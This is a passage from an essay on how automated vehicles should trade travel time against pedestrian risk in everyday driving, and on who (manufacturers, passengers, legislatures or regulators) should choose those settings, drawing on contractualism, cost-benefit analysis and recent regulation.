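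### What could each person accept beforehand?

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism is the most developed alternative to adding up everyone's gains and losses. According to Scanlon, an act is wrong if it would be ruled out by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) illustrates this with a choice between killing one man, Bob, and letting ten million people suffer slight discomfort. Objections have to come from individuals, so the ten million cannot combine theirs. Bob's objection is stronger than any one of theirs, so killing him is wrong.

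Because nobody at the crosswalk knows who Bob is, contractualists disagree about whether a person's objection should depend on their prospects before the risk is taken or on how things turn out. Aaron James defends the first position, called the ex ante view, as does Frick (2015) in *Contractualism and social risk*. Its supporters discount each possible harm by its probability and then favour the person with the strongest claim.

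One of Frick's examples is mass vaccination. If a vaccine is a good gamble for one child, vaccinating a million children is a million good gambles, even if some of the children will almost certainly die. Each child's parents could accept the programme for that child's sake, without having to sacrifice the child for the others.

The faster crosswalk setting can pass the same test. Suppose the fleet serves ten million people, who all ride and walk about equally often. With the faster setting, each person saves about five minutes a year and faces an extra 1-in-10-million chance of being killed. At the official values, the time is worth $1.84 and the risk costs $1.37. Each person has reason to accept the faster setting, so ex ante contractualism agrees with cost-benefit analysis. In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, Fried (2015) argues that the two will usually agree, because people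 who face similar risks and benefits will choose whatever does the most good on average.

Cost-benefit analysis and ex ante contractualism can disagree when the risks and benefits go to different people. Suppose the risk of the one expected death is spread evenly over 100,000 people who live near the crosswalks and never use the fleet. Each has a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, a risk valued at $137 using the official figures, while each passenger saves only $1.84 worth of time. An ex ante contractualist would tell the fleet to slow down. The cost-benefit result doesn't change, because the totals are the same.

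This seems to be an advantage of the ex ante view, but a setting can also be acceptable on that view and fail a cost-benefit analysis. Suppose only 200,000 people use the fleet, and slowing down would take about four hours a year from each of them, worth $92. The faster setting kills five pedestrians a year, but the risk is spread over ten million people who never ride. Each has a 1-in-2-million chance of being killed that year, a risk valued at less than $7. No pedestrian's objection is as strong as a passenger's, so the faster setting is acceptable on the ex ante view. It fails a cost-benefit analysis because the five lives are worth $68.5 million and the passengers' time only $18.4 million.

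Sophia Reibetanz found the same problem in an example that Fried discusses. A hundred labourers are working in a field with a hidden mine that will seriously injure one of them. Someone nearby can disarm it but will catch pneumonia as a result. The injury is ten times as bad as pneumonia, but each labourer has only a 1% chance of suffering it, so each labourer's objection, discounted by that chance, is a tenth as strong as the rescuer's. On this reasoning, the rescuer may leave the mine alone, which almost everybody finds unacceptable.

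John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, describes a related difficulty in public health as a tension between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk. John argues that the ex ante view fits many intuitions about such cases but may not fit all of them. The crosswalk example suggests why, because the view protects people from concentrated risks but a company could still cause more deaths with less objection by spreading the risk more thinly.

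### The complaint of the person who dies

The ex post view avoids this problem by giving full weight to the complaint of whoever will be killed. If five people will die, it makes no difference that each of the ten million was unlikely to be one of them. Fried reads Scanlon as holding this view. In the passages Fried quotes, Scanlon begins with the heaviest burden a principle could impose and looks at it from the standpoint of someone seriously injured. A pedestrian's death is much worse than anyone's two-second delay, so on this view the fleet has to slow down.

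But the slower setting will also kill someone eventually, and that person could demand a lower speed still. The argument can continue until the cars move at walking pace or stop altogether. Fried uses John Broome's phrase "moral gridlock" for this result, since someone could veto almost any useful activity. According to Endörfer, James makes the same criticism, that on this view "complaints of death will always carry the day".

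Scanlon tried to avoid gridlock by allowing risky activities if people take reasonable precautions. In one of his examples, a television technician trapped under live wires must be rescued at once, even if this interrupts a World Cup broadcast for millions of viewers. But a company may build new transmission towers to improve reception, even though some of its workers will probably suffer injuries just as bad. Fried doubts that this avoids adding up harms and benefits. At the crosswalk, it is hard to decide whether slowing down for two more seconds is a reasonable precaution without considering how much time drivers lose and how many people it saves.

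Endörfer defends a less restrictive ex post view, which gives full weight only to foreseeable harms. A harm is foreseeable if the probability that at least one person suffers it is close to 100%. Endörfer says that, in the simplest case, this happens when each of n people has about a 1 in n chance of being harmed. That gives only a 63% chance that somebody is harmed, but the threshold could be set higher.

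Any threshold creates a problem for fleets. With a million passes a year, the faster setting has only a 0.1% chance of killing somebody that year. A small company could therefore use it while a large company could not, although their cars pose the same danger to a pedestrian. The large company could try to escape the objection by splitting into a thousand smaller ones. Counting deaths over a longer period only postpones the problem.

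Fried argues that moral judgments about risk should not depend so heavily on how many events people count together. If a vaccine kills one person in a million and ten million people receive it, "one in a million" and "ten deaths" describe the same risk. Fried criticises James Lenman for suggesting that governments should meet a stricter standard than individual drivers partly because governments impose small risks on so many people. On Fried's reading, this could make 40 mph acceptable for one driver on a city street while requiring a 25 mph limit for everybody.

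This criticism also limits what we can conclude from the scale of automated driving. If a human driver and an automated car pose the same risk and bring the same benefits each time they pass a crosswalk, the size of the fleet is no reason to require the automated car to drive more slowly.

### Choosing before anyone is in danger

Some philosophers think people may accept a risky policy in advance but may not carry it out against an identified victim. Frances Kamm considers an ambulance that, by speeding, saves five patients for every pedestrian it kills. Kamm thinks a town may adopt this policy but may not prevent the ambulance from braking for a pedestrian in its path, even if braking would mean that five patients die. By then, the pedestrian no longer has any reason to accept the risk.

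Fried objects that this makes the right answer depend on when someone asks the question, even though the pedestrian is the same person who earlier had good reason to accept the policy. Fried suspects that the difference has more to do with how we feel when we can see the person who is about to die. Parfit, in a passage Fried quotes, offered a moral reason for the difference. Great efforts to rescue known people, such as trapped miners, express solidarity with everyone in the community in a way that preventing statistical deaths does not.

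This disagreement matters less for the crosswalk than it might seem. A car with the faster setting still brakes as hard as it can when it detects a pedestrian, so it resembles Kamm's speeding ambulance rather than the one that cannot brake. Someone who agrees with Kamm could accept the faster setting and still forbid software that saves its passengers time by driving on after detecting a pedestrian.

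*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting a person's complaint when the harm is objectively unlikely, but not when it only seems unlikely because information is missing. A child may already be standing behind the van when the car sets its speed. Part of the uncertainty is then only missing information, so on this proposal the child's complaint should be discounted less. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen would count both the harm people actually suffer and the risks they have to live with.

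Compensation could also make the ex post view less restrictive. Endörfer's example is Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm to falling aircraft debris. Ten million people live under flight paths, each with a one-in-a-million chance of such an injury, and fully compensating each injured person would cost $500,000. Paying everyone 50 cents in advance has the same expected value for each person as paying $500,000 to those who are hurt. An ex ante contractualist therefore has trouble explaining why Jeb deserves more than 50 cents, and Endörfer calls that result callous.

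Ordinary risk aversion could explain why people would prefer the $500,000, but Endörfer replies that a somewhat larger payment in advance would overcome it. The objection is persuasive for injuries. A pedestrian who loses a leg because a fleet's setting saved its passengers two seconds has a strong claim to compensation, even if the setting was reasonable. But no payment can compensate someone who has died, so compensation cannot solve the hardest part of the crosswalk case.

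### A fair exchange of risks

Sven Ove Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by other people and asks when overriding it is fair. In a 2003 article, Hansson argues that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Ordinary driving is a rough example, since drivers endanger each other and each gets the freedom to drive in return.

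Automated vehicles can upset this exchange. A company that runs a fleet can't be physically injured, and a pedestrian who never rides doesn't benefit from the two seconds that passengers save. Goodall takes from Hansson the question of whether redistribution or compensation could change how fair an arrangement is. Another of Hansson's questions is whether some of the people at risk cannot be informed or included in the decision, as is the case for small children near a crosswalk.

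The company could reply that its cars are safer than human drivers, so even people who never ride in them benefit from the fleet. That may make the fleet as a whole a fair exchange, but it is a weaker defence of the faster setting, because those people would benefit more if the same fleet used the slower setting. Endörfer cites a similar principle from Yunmeng Cai, that people can reasonably reject a risk if a similar benefit is available at lower risk. A loss of two seconds may be small enough for the benefit to count as similar.

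The approaches recommend the following in the three versions of the crosswalk case:

| Who saves time, and who is at risk | Deaths a year | Cost-benefit | Ex ante | Ex post | Hansson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same 10 million people | 1 | Keep speed | Keep speed | Slow down | Keep speed |
| 10 million passengers; 100,000 residents | 1 | Keep speed | Slow down | Slow down | Slow down or compensate |
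| 200,000 passengers; 10 million pedestrians | 5 | Slow down | Keep speed | Slow down | Slow down or compensate |

The table applies the ex post view without an exception for reasonable precautions. Hansson's criterion is less exact than the others, and people could disagree about what counts as an equitable system. But it gives plausible answers in all three cases because it depends on who benefits as well as who is at risk. A company could approximate it by calculating the total cost and then checking whether any group bears a risk without getting much in return. Cost-benefit analysis includes only the first step, and the ex ante view can overlook many deaths if no individual was in much danger.

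### Does a safer fleet excuse its remaining faults?

The same questions arise when people compare a whole fleet with human drivers. A fleet has a "positive risk balance" if it causes less harm overall than human drivers would. In 2017, a German ethics commission made this a condition for licensing automated systems. Koopman and Widen (2024) agree in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that a positive risk balance is necessary, but argue that it is not enough.

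A fleet's risk is also hard to measure. In Pennsylvania, the most dangerous type of road has about five times as many deaths per mile as the safest, so a fleet can look safe just because of where it drives. Better equipment can also make a fleet look safe, an effect Koopman and Widen call a risk subsidy. They imagine automated vehicles with a 10% lower death rate than human-driven cars, entirely because they all have automatic emergency braking and many older cars do not. A person driving one of the new vehicles would be safer than its software.

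Even an accurate total can hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. Koopman and Widen quote a later remark by Goodall that a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians may be unacceptable, even though it saves 900 lives overall. A 2020 European Commission report recommended that no category of road user should face a higher risk than before, and that vehicles should adapt their behaviour to reduce existing inequalities. Early deployment can also transfer risk over time, if people on the road today face more danger so that the technology will be safer later.

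Koopman and Widen treat negligent driving as a separate problem. If an automated car runs a red light and kills a pedestrian, they think its manufacturer should answer for this as a human driver would. They write that a person who has saved a thousand lives does not get "a coupon for one free homicide". They also warn against counting only the crashes for which the automated car is to blame. If other drivers hit a fleet's cars twice as often as they hit human-driven ones, people still get hurt, even if the other drivers are always at fault.

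In a 2025 interview with Autonomous Vehicle International, Koopman called a positive risk balance "the starting point for safety, not the ending point". He wants companies to meet minimum standards for total risk, risk transfer, negligence, specific dangerous behaviour and fairness before they optimise anything else.

The main reply is that people also die while we wait for better cars. Koopman and Widen attribute this argument to Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, whose 2017 report popularised the idea of deploying automated vehicles once they are 10% safer than human drivers. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 80 car occupants and 20 pedestrians a year, and a fleet replacing them would kill 25 of each. Keeping the fleet off the road would spare five pedestrians a year, but 55 more car occupants would die. Those occupants would have complaints too, so even an ex post contractualist could not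 simply side with the pedestrians.

Koopman and Widen answer that nobody can be sure of such a benefit in the early years. When they wrote, robotaxi companies had driven perhaps one to three million miles each, while Americans had about one road death per 74 million miles. The uncertainty is smaller now, at least for Waymo, which had driven 271 million miles without a driver by June 2026 and reported far fewer serious injuries than human drivers would have caused. Deaths are still too rare for a close comparison. At the rate Koopman and Widen cite, human drivers would have had only about four over that distance.

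The harm caused by delay is a strong reason to let a safer fleet operate, but it does not excuse the fleet's faults. Holding a manufacturer responsible when one of its cars runs a red light doesn't require taking all its cars off the road, though the threat of large damages might make some companies deploy more slowly. A company can also correct a transfer of risk from some road users to others without withdrawing its fleet, if it can update the software while the cars stay in service.

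A company may not know at first why its cars hit too many pedestrians, but it can usually make them drive more slowly near crosswalks until its engineers find out. If the slower driving saved all five of the additional pedestrians, it would be worth a delay of up to seven seconds on each of a billion passes, at the official values.

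## Who should choose the settings

When a company programs its cars to slow down near crosswalks, it decides for pedestrians, its passengers and the drivers behind its cars, very few of whom it has asked. Even if its engineers have weighed the risks well, people can still question whether the company has the right to decide.

Himmelreich calls who should choose the settings a political question, separate from the moral question of how a car should drive. He compares this to eating meat. Each person can decide whether eating meat is wrong, but how a society should regulate it is a separate question, because people who disagree have to live under the same rules. Someone who thinks eating meat is wrong may still want the law to permit it. And even if everybody agreed it was wrong, a private company might have no authority to regulate it.

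A person driving past the half-hidden crosswalk mostly faces the moral question. Choosing the fleet's setting also raises the political one, because a parent who wants every car to crawl past the van and a commuter who would accept a little more danger have to share the street with the same cars. Himmelreich thinks a good answer has to recognize that people often disagree for good reasons, that they should have some freedom to act on their own judgment even when it is mistaken, and that whoever makes a rule needs legitimate authority to make it. A moral theory alone can't supply that authority, since many people reject the theory. A survey can't supply it either, because it measures how many people want each speed, not whether the majority may impose its choice on everyone else.

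The philosopher Geoff Keeling objected in 2020 that a society might agree on something immoral. A majority could decide, for example, that cars should leave cyclists very little room. Brändle and Schmidt (2021), in *Autonomous Driving and Public Reason*, look for a middle position in the work of John Rawls. They would start from moral commitments that all reasonable citizens share, whatever their religion or philosophy, and work these into a coherent set. A rule for automated vehicles would be acceptable if it belonged to that set.

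Shared commitments are enough to reject a car that stops less readily for Black pedestrians, even without a complete moral theory. But they probably don't determine whether to pass the van at 25 or 30 km/h, so somebody has to choose within the range they leave open. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015), an early version of the study of crash dilemmas by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, names three groups that could choose: manufacturers, consumers and governments. Alternatively, existing traffic law may already have made most of the choice.

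### Manufacturers

Manufacturers choose most settings today, and they have advantages. They know what their sensors can detect, they can correct a bad setting within weeks, and competition between them lets several approaches run side by side. If a regulator had set the speed for passing parked vans in 2018, it would have based that speed on cars much less capable than today's.

However, a company answers mainly to its customers and investors rather than to pedestrians. The Wall Street Journal's *How Will Self Driving Cars Learn to Make Life and Death Choices* (2024) points out that a robotaxi company can make more trips, and more profit, if its cars drive faster. If a trip takes 20 minutes, including the drive to the pick-up, saving one minute lets each car make about 5% more trips a day. The company gets the extra fares, while people outside the car bear much of any extra danger. Waymo's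 move to a more assertive driving style had some benefits for other drivers, but the company itself decided how much those benefits mattered.

Experts on automated driving also expect designers to look after passengers. In the interviews for *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, one expert advised against unnecessary yielding where it could confuse or unsettle the people in the car. That may be good advice, but a pedestrian might disagree about when yielding is unnecessary.

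Competition can also keep a safer method from spreading. Suppose one company finds that its cars detect children earlier if the software looks for feet beneath parked vehicles. A good safety record attracts passengers and helps to win permits, so the company has a reason to keep the method secret. Companies do sometimes share safety improvements. Volvo let other manufacturers use its patent on the three-point seat belt, and Mobileye published its formula for safe distances. But behavior learned by a neural network is harder to transfer to another company's cars than a seat belt or a formula, because it depends on the rest of the network and on the sensors that feed it.

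Test cases are easier to share than driving software. After a near miss, a company could publish where everyone was and how fast they were moving, and competitors could test their own software on the same scene. This would reveal little about how the first company's software works, and the company wouldn't need to publish anyone's name or face. A regulator could require companies to share these cases without telling them how their cars should drive.

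Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021) report in *Ethics of automated vehicles* that the developers they spoke to would rather have clear guidance than decide for themselves how cars should behave in difficult situations. One of the five researchers worked at Jaguar Land Rover. Guidance would be convenient for manufacturers, who could say after a crash that they had followed the rules. But the developers' preference also weakens the argument that public rules would take away a freedom they value.

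### Passengers

Himmelreich suggests letting passengers set at least some of the driving parameters, and developed the idea in a 2022 article, "No Wheel but a Dial". Himmelreich argues there that the existing arguments for passenger settings and for mandatory settings both fail, but uses them to identify what any good scheme would have to achieve, and then proposes a form of passenger control that would achieve it.

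Tesla already lets drivers choose how cautiously its driver-assistance system drives. The owner's manual section *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* lists five speed profiles. "Sloth", the default, keeps the car under the speed limit. "Chill" uses slower lanes and changes lanes as little as possible, and "Standard" matches the flow of traffic. "Hurry" drives faster and changes lanes more often, and "Mad Max" is faster still, with even more lane changes. The car keeps the driver's last choice, so the cautious default applies only until someone changes it.

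A Tesla with this system is not an automated vehicle in the sense used here, because a person must supervise it. The release notes in Tessie's *Version 2026.15.6* warn that the car's speed may differ from the speed limit and that the driver is responsible for controlling it. A robotaxi passenger in the back seat could hardly accept that responsibility, so if a company offered passengers a profile that broke the speed limit, the company would be the obvious one to blame.

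Many people like the idea of choosing their own settings. IEET's *Here's a Terrible Idea*, a repost of a 2014 essay by Patrick Lin, cites a survey in which 44% of respondents wanted a personal ethics setting and only 12% wanted the manufacturer to decide in advance. Lin was writing about crash dilemmas, as were Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller, who made the best-known argument against personal settings in 2017. They argued that personal settings would probably lead to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off. If other people's cars protect their own passengers no matter who else is harmed, I had better have such a car too. But if everyone has one, more people die in total, and each of us is in more danger than if all the cars minimised deaths. They concluded that a mandatory setting would be in everybody's interest, including that of people who would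 have chosen the selfish one.

The argument carries over to everyday driving. Suppose that a pushy setting saves its passenger two minutes a day by cutting into gaps, but costs other people four minutes in total because they have to brake. In a large town, one passenger's daily gain or loss would be:

| | Everyone else is considerate | Everyone else is pushy |
|---|---|---|
| **Passenger chooses considerate** | 0 minutes | 4 minutes lost |
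| **Passenger chooses pushy** | 2 minutes gained | 2 minutes lost |

A passenger gains two minutes by choosing the pushy setting, whatever other people choose, but if everyone chooses it, everyone loses two minutes a day. The same can happen with risk, when a car makes its own passenger safer by moving towards a smaller vehicle.

This is a good reason to keep passengers from choosing settings that burden other people, but it doesn't apply to settings that affect only the passengers. How quickly a car pulls away on an empty road, or whether it takes a smooth route or a fast one, is mostly their own business. Himmelreich's example of left turns is less clear, because asking the car to avoid them does others little harm, while asking it to turn through small gaps puts oncoming drivers in more danger.

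A dial could let passengers make the car more cautious than a public minimum, but not less. It would also need an upper limit on caution, because a car that crawls along a busy road delays everyone behind it. Any charge for a faster setting would matter too. Himmelreich's 2018 article raises the possibility that people late for a meeting could pay to get through traffic faster. If the payment bought priority over other road users, richer passengers would get through junctions first while everyone else waited.

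Passengers may be less eager to hurry than the prisoner's dilemma implies. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) found that people tended to prefer a significantly more defensive style than their own. They picked the style they thought was theirs, but they drove more aggressively than that. In the simulator study *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), participants also preferred a passive style and found it the most trustworthy. Neither result shows what people would choose when they are about to miss a train, and a few cars set to drive aggressively can make traffic worse for many set to drive considerately. Still, the studies suggest that a cautious default would suit most passengers most of the time.

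The chapter *Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings* gives defaults a larger role and argues for a mixed scheme in which the authorities prescribe the default settings. *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* rejects both personal and mandatory settings. Even if that view is right for crash dilemmas, it can't apply to the half-hidden crosswalk, because a car has to pass the van at some speed.

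Giving passengers a dial also leaves much of the original question unanswered, because somebody still has to decide what each position does. Reed and colleagues raise this objection to a proposed "ethical knob" with altruistic, impartial and egoistic modes. And nearly half of Waymo's miles are driven with no passenger to turn the dial.

### Existing law

Chris Gerdes, an emeritus professor of mechanical engineering at Stanford, thinks society has already given automated vehicles most of the guidance they need. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), an interview about work with Ford, Gerdes describes traffic law as part of a social contract that drivers have developed over more than a century. Court decisions and instructions to juries fill in the details. Under this contract, drivers owe other road users a duty of care and must follow the traffic code unless they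 have to break it to avoid a collision. For example, a car keeps its duty of care if it crosses a double yellow line, with no oncoming traffic, to avoid hitting a cyclist.

Unlike the other candidates, legislatures and courts already have the authority to make rules for driving, and people on the street already know roughly what to expect under those rules. Gerdes therefore rejects the "naturalistic" approach, in which an automated car speeds because the human drivers around it are speeding.

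The duty of care is less helpful for choosing a number. Gerdes thinks it comes down to a few simple rules, such as keeping a safe following distance and driving at a reasonable and prudent speed. Engineers can turn these rules into safety margins around the car. But "reasonable and prudent" doesn't specify a speed. The law excludes reckless settings but allows a range of others, and a jury could accept either 25 or 30 km/h as a speed for passing the van.

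British law doesn't give engineers a figure either. As Reed and colleagues explain, the Road Traffic Act 1988 compares a driver with a "competent and careful" one. Driving below that standard is careless, and driving far below it is dangerous if the danger would be obvious to a competent and careful driver.

Human drivers often exceed the speed limit slightly, and the police rarely notice or prosecute. An automated vehicle records its own speed, so the authorities could in principle find every lapse. Its makers have to decide whether it should follow the written limit or the one police actually enforce. Gerdes favors the written limit, which is clear and easy to defend. On a road where most people speed, though, this may leave the car driving more slowly than the traffic around it.

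A strict reading of the rule also causes trouble when there is no imminent collision. A car stopped behind a double-parked truck would be crossing the double yellow line only to avoid a long wait, so it would have to stay there unless the local code makes an exception for obstructions. A legislature could write such an exception, and that would be better than leaving each company to decide which laws it may ignore.

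The Law Commission of England and Wales received 178 responses to a consultation paper that asked, among other things, when an automated vehicle might speed or drive onto the pavement. Reed and colleagues read the published answers and found that respondents disagreed. Some would never allow speeding. Others would allow it for a few seconds, such as to finish overtaking before an oncoming car arrived, but nobody wanted cars to go far above the limit. Most would let a car mount the kerb as a last resort to avoid a collision, a small majority would allow it for an emergency vehicle, and about a third would allow it to keep traffic moving. The respondents were mostly organisations and people who knew the subject, so more expertise would probably not have made them agree.

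### Regulators and legislatures

Public authorities can make rules for all companies at once. A cautious company then doesn't lose passengers to a less cautious one, and people who never ride in the cars have some influence through their votes. The main objection is that officials know less about the software than its makers do and change their rules slowly. Companies can also lobby officials.

A public rule can specify how a car must drive, or it can require the company to show that its car is safe enough. Companies usually show this with a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risks are acceptable. The second kind of rule may not settle everyday driving decisions, because two companies could present equally good safety cases while their cars pass the van at different speeds.

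The European Commission's 2020 report, written by a group of experts, makes twenty recommendations. Santoni de Sio (2021) presents the main ones in *The European Commission report on ethics of connected and automated vehicles*. The fifth is that cars should reduce existing inequalities in risk. Under the sixth, the outcome of an unavoidable crash is acceptable if it follows from the way the car distributes risk all the time, in pursuit of safety and equality between groups. The recommendation doesn't prescribe what the car should do in such a crash. This means judging a car by its everyday settings, although the recommendations give no figures and are not binding.

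Germany passed a law on autonomous driving in 2021. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, credits it with taking the worldwide lead. The law puts human life first when harm is unavoidable and forbids weighing lives by personal characteristics. For ordinary traffic, it mostly relies on the existing rules of the road.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to draw up a statement of safety principles, which must aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. In 2025 the government asked for evidence on what the principles should contain. This standard is stricter than a comparison with the average driver, because the average includes crashes caused by drunk, tired and reckless people. But it doesn't determine exact settings such as the speed for passing a van, because careful and competent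 drivers choose different speeds.

The United Nations' 2026 global regulation on automated driving systems also relies mainly on safety cases. Manufacturers must show how they manage safety, support their claims with evidence from tests, and keep monitoring their vehicles in use. Regulation 157 is much more exact and sets minimum time gaps, but it covers only lane keeping.

| Instrument | Does it fix everyday driving? |
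|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | Yes, for a few settings such as the minimum time gap |
| European recommendations, 2020 | No, but they say how risk should be shared |
| German act, 2021 | Mostly through existing traffic rules |
| British act, 2024 | No, it sets an overall standard of safety |
| UN global regulation, 2026 | Mostly no, it requires evidence that the system is safe |

There are good reasons to prefer a safety case. A fixed gap or speed can become out of date when brakes and sensors improve, and no regulator could list a number for every street. But a safety case covers only whether a car is safe enough. If a regulator asks only for a safety case, the company still decides how much delay a little extra safety is worth and whether cyclists or drivers should get the extra room.

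### Public goals for the software

Reed and colleagues want governments to choose the settings. They propose an "ethical goal function", a mathematical statement of the software's goals and how much each should count. Elected legislators would be responsible for it, after a public consultation. An international body could design the common framework, and each country's transport ministry would then fill in its own values, so a car might switch sets at a border. Neither passengers nor companies could alter the function, but companies could give their cars a comfortable or sporty style within its limits. The authorities would revise it as they saw how the cars behaved.

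The proposal would let voters influence the political choice. But if the function specifies exactly how much safety a second of travel time is worth, a "sporty" brand may have little left to choose. If it leaves that open, companies will keep making the trade-off that matters most in everyday driving. Reed and colleagues would have the software put safety above travel time and comfort, and everyone who voted in an online poll at a 2021 conference agreed. Taken literally, though, that ranking would rule out driving at all, because every trip carries some risk.

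They also argue that people have to write the function because a car can't learn ethics from examples. They may have underestimated what networks can learn, but their proposal doesn't depend on that argument. A public body could use the function to test cars rather than to steer them. It could run each company's software through the same few thousand everyday scenes, score the results, and reject software that scored too low, while leaving companies free to build their software however they liked.

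What should the function contain? Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025), in *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, tried out a way of asking the public. (Leon Kester and Marieke Martens worked on both papers.) They write the function, in its simplest form, as

$$U(x) = \sum_i w_i\,u_i(A_i(x))$$

Here x is a possible outcome, and each A is something that might matter about it, such as physical harm or arrival time. For each A, u gives a score and w is the weight on that score. The car would choose the action with the highest total.

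The researchers gave 100 people on a university campus a series of traffic scenarios, some critical, with lives at stake, and others ordinary. For each one, participants rated how relevant various considerations were, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). Some of the average ratings were:

| Consideration | Ordinary scenarios | Critical scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 3.91 | 4.61 |
| Damage to the automated car | 3.80 | 2.01 |
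| How vulnerable a person seems | 3.27 | 3.55 |
| Whether the car obeys the law | 3.07 | 2.42 |
| Arrival time | 2.37 | 1.99 |
| Social status | 1.63 | 1.86 |

Participants cared significantly more about the law and about damage to the car when nobody's life was at stake. Only about half thought the list was complete. Their suggestions led the researchers to add harm to the environment and energy efficiency, which matter mainly in ordinary driving. A study of crash dilemmas alone might have missed these two concerns.

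These ratings can't serve as weights. If a death and the complete loss of a car each counted as one unit on their own scales, a function that used the ordinary ratings as weights would treat one death as about as bad as losing 1.03 cars. Participants said only that both considerations were relevant. To find a weight, researchers would have to ask how much of one thing people would give up for another, such as how many seconds of delay they would accept to halve the danger at a crosswalk.

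Gros and colleagues suggest that the weights may need to change between ordinary and critical situations. This could count the low probability of harm twice. Physical harm may have seemed less relevant in ordinary scenarios because it was unlikely, but driving software already multiplies each harm by its probability. If the software also gave physical harm a lower weight in those scenarios, it would take too many small risks. A single set of weights would make a car's decisions depend mostly on dents and delays when nobody is in danger, and mostly on harm to people when somebody is.

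All the participants were between 18 and 34, and most were under 25. Gros and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may be biased, and say that they were testing the method and that the legislator should make the final choice of considerations. A larger study would need more old people and parents of small children, who have different reasons to worry about crosswalks. Most voters have no opinion about a weight of 3.80 but can tell whether a car has come too close, so the study could also let people watch simulated traffic under several settings before they choose, as Reed and colleagues recommend.

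Public bodies don't have to choose every setting. They could forbid differences in treatment that nobody can justify, limit the risk to people outside the car, and decide roughly how much delay a reduction in risk is worth. Within those limits, companies could choose the methods, and passengers could choose how comfortable the ride is. Companies should also have to publish what their cars do, such as their typical speed past a half-hidden crosswalk, because voters can't object to settings they don't know about.

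### When the damages depend on income

Himmelreich, drawing on a 2017 article by the legal scholar Bryan Casey, noted that damages in American law can depend on the victim's income. Even within public limits, this gives a company a financial reason to have its cars drive less carefully in poor areas.

Suppose that each extra second a car spends passing a crosswalk costs the company c in lost business, and that the chance of killing somebody halves with every h seconds of extra time. If a death costs the company D in damages and r is the chance of a death on one pass, the company's total cost is lowest when

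$$D \times r = \frac{c\,h}{\ln 2}$$

The right-hand side is the same in every district, so the company chooses settings that make its expected damages per pass equal everywhere. The risk of death is therefore highest where the damages for a death are lowest. If c is one cent and h is two seconds, expected damages are about 2.9 cents per pass. In a rich district where a death costs the company $8 million, the cheapest setting kills 3.6 people per billion passes. In a poor district where a death costs $2 million, the cheapest setting takes four seconds less per pass than in the rich district and kills 14.4 people per billion passes.

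These figures are invented. Real damages also cover losses other than income, such as a family's loss of companionship, which weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it. If these losses add $3 million to both awards, the cheapest settings still kill 2.6 people per billion passes in the rich district and 5.8 in the poor one.

There appears to be no published evidence that any company does this. A company that did it knowingly would risk a scandal and punitive damages, which could easily cost more than it saved. Automated vehicles have also killed too few people for software to learn the pattern from fatal crashes.

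Minor collisions are much more common than serious ones, and repairs cost more where people drive expensive cars. If engineers trained driving software to keep the total cost of claims low and let it use its location, it might become more careful in rich neighbourhoods without anyone intending this. People walking there would be safer as a side effect.

Changing the law of damages would be difficult, and Himmelreich asks whether it would make sense to change it only for automated vehicles. A simpler remedy is to regulate the settings and leave the law of damages as it is. The US Department of Transportation already values every life equally in its calculations, whatever the person earns. Regulators could require driving software to do the same, and to ignore the price of the cars around it when people might get hurt.

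Engineers could check for the problem by running the same simulated crosswalk at different map locations and comparing the speeds. An outsider could check with a radar gun by measuring how fast a fleet's cars pass similar crosswalks in rich and poor districts.

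## Everyday driving compared with crash dilemmas

A person with a radar gun can measure in an afternoon how fast a fleet's cars pass a crosswalk, but might wait years to see one of those cars in a crash dilemma. Philosophers and newspapers have given crash dilemmas far more attention than crosswalks. In *Never Mind the Trolley*, Himmelreich (2018) thinks this overstates their importance. He grants that crash dilemmas help philosophers look for principles, give psychologists something to test and hold students' attention. They also expose a conflict between the cars people approve of and the cars they would use. But he has four worries about treating them as the central problem.

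### Control and unavoidable collisions

The first worry is that a crash dilemma requires a car that cannot avoid a collision but still has enough control to determine whom it hits. This is logically possible, but Himmelreich doubts that it happens often, given how engineers build cars and how traffic works, and considers two ways it might happen.

One way a crash dilemma could arise is that part of the car fails. Himmelreich assumes that failures tend to come together, so a car that has lost its brakes has probably lost other functions too. Such a car can neither avoid the collision nor choose whom to hit. If the failure is minor enough that the car can still choose, it may also be able to avoid the crash.

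In another version of the dilemma, the car works perfectly and a pedestrian suddenly appears in front of it. At low speed, the car has time to steer into a wall instead, but the pedestrian might die, while the passenger would probably only be injured. People who say that the car should hit the wall may be favoring the pedestrian over the passenger, or may just prefer an injury to a death. At high speed, the harms are equal because both crashes would be fatal. But Himmelreich argues that a speed high enough to ensure the passenger's death probably leaves the car too little control to steer toward one or the other.

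The high-speed step is the weakest. Suppose a car reacts in half a second and its tyres can provide 7 m/s² of either braking or sideways acceleration. It has to move 2 metres sideways to get around the pedestrian.

| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Distance needed to steer around |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 9 m | 10 m |
| 50 km/h | 21 m | 17 m |
| 100 km/h | 69 m | 35 m |

At 30 km/h, a car that is too close to stop is also too close to swerve. At 100 km/h, there is a 34-metre stretch in which it can swerve but not stop. If swerving would take it into a tunnel wall, it can choose what to hit but cannot avoid a collision. These figures overstate how well a car can swerve, because a real car takes time to turn and may slide, but the stretch still grows with speed.

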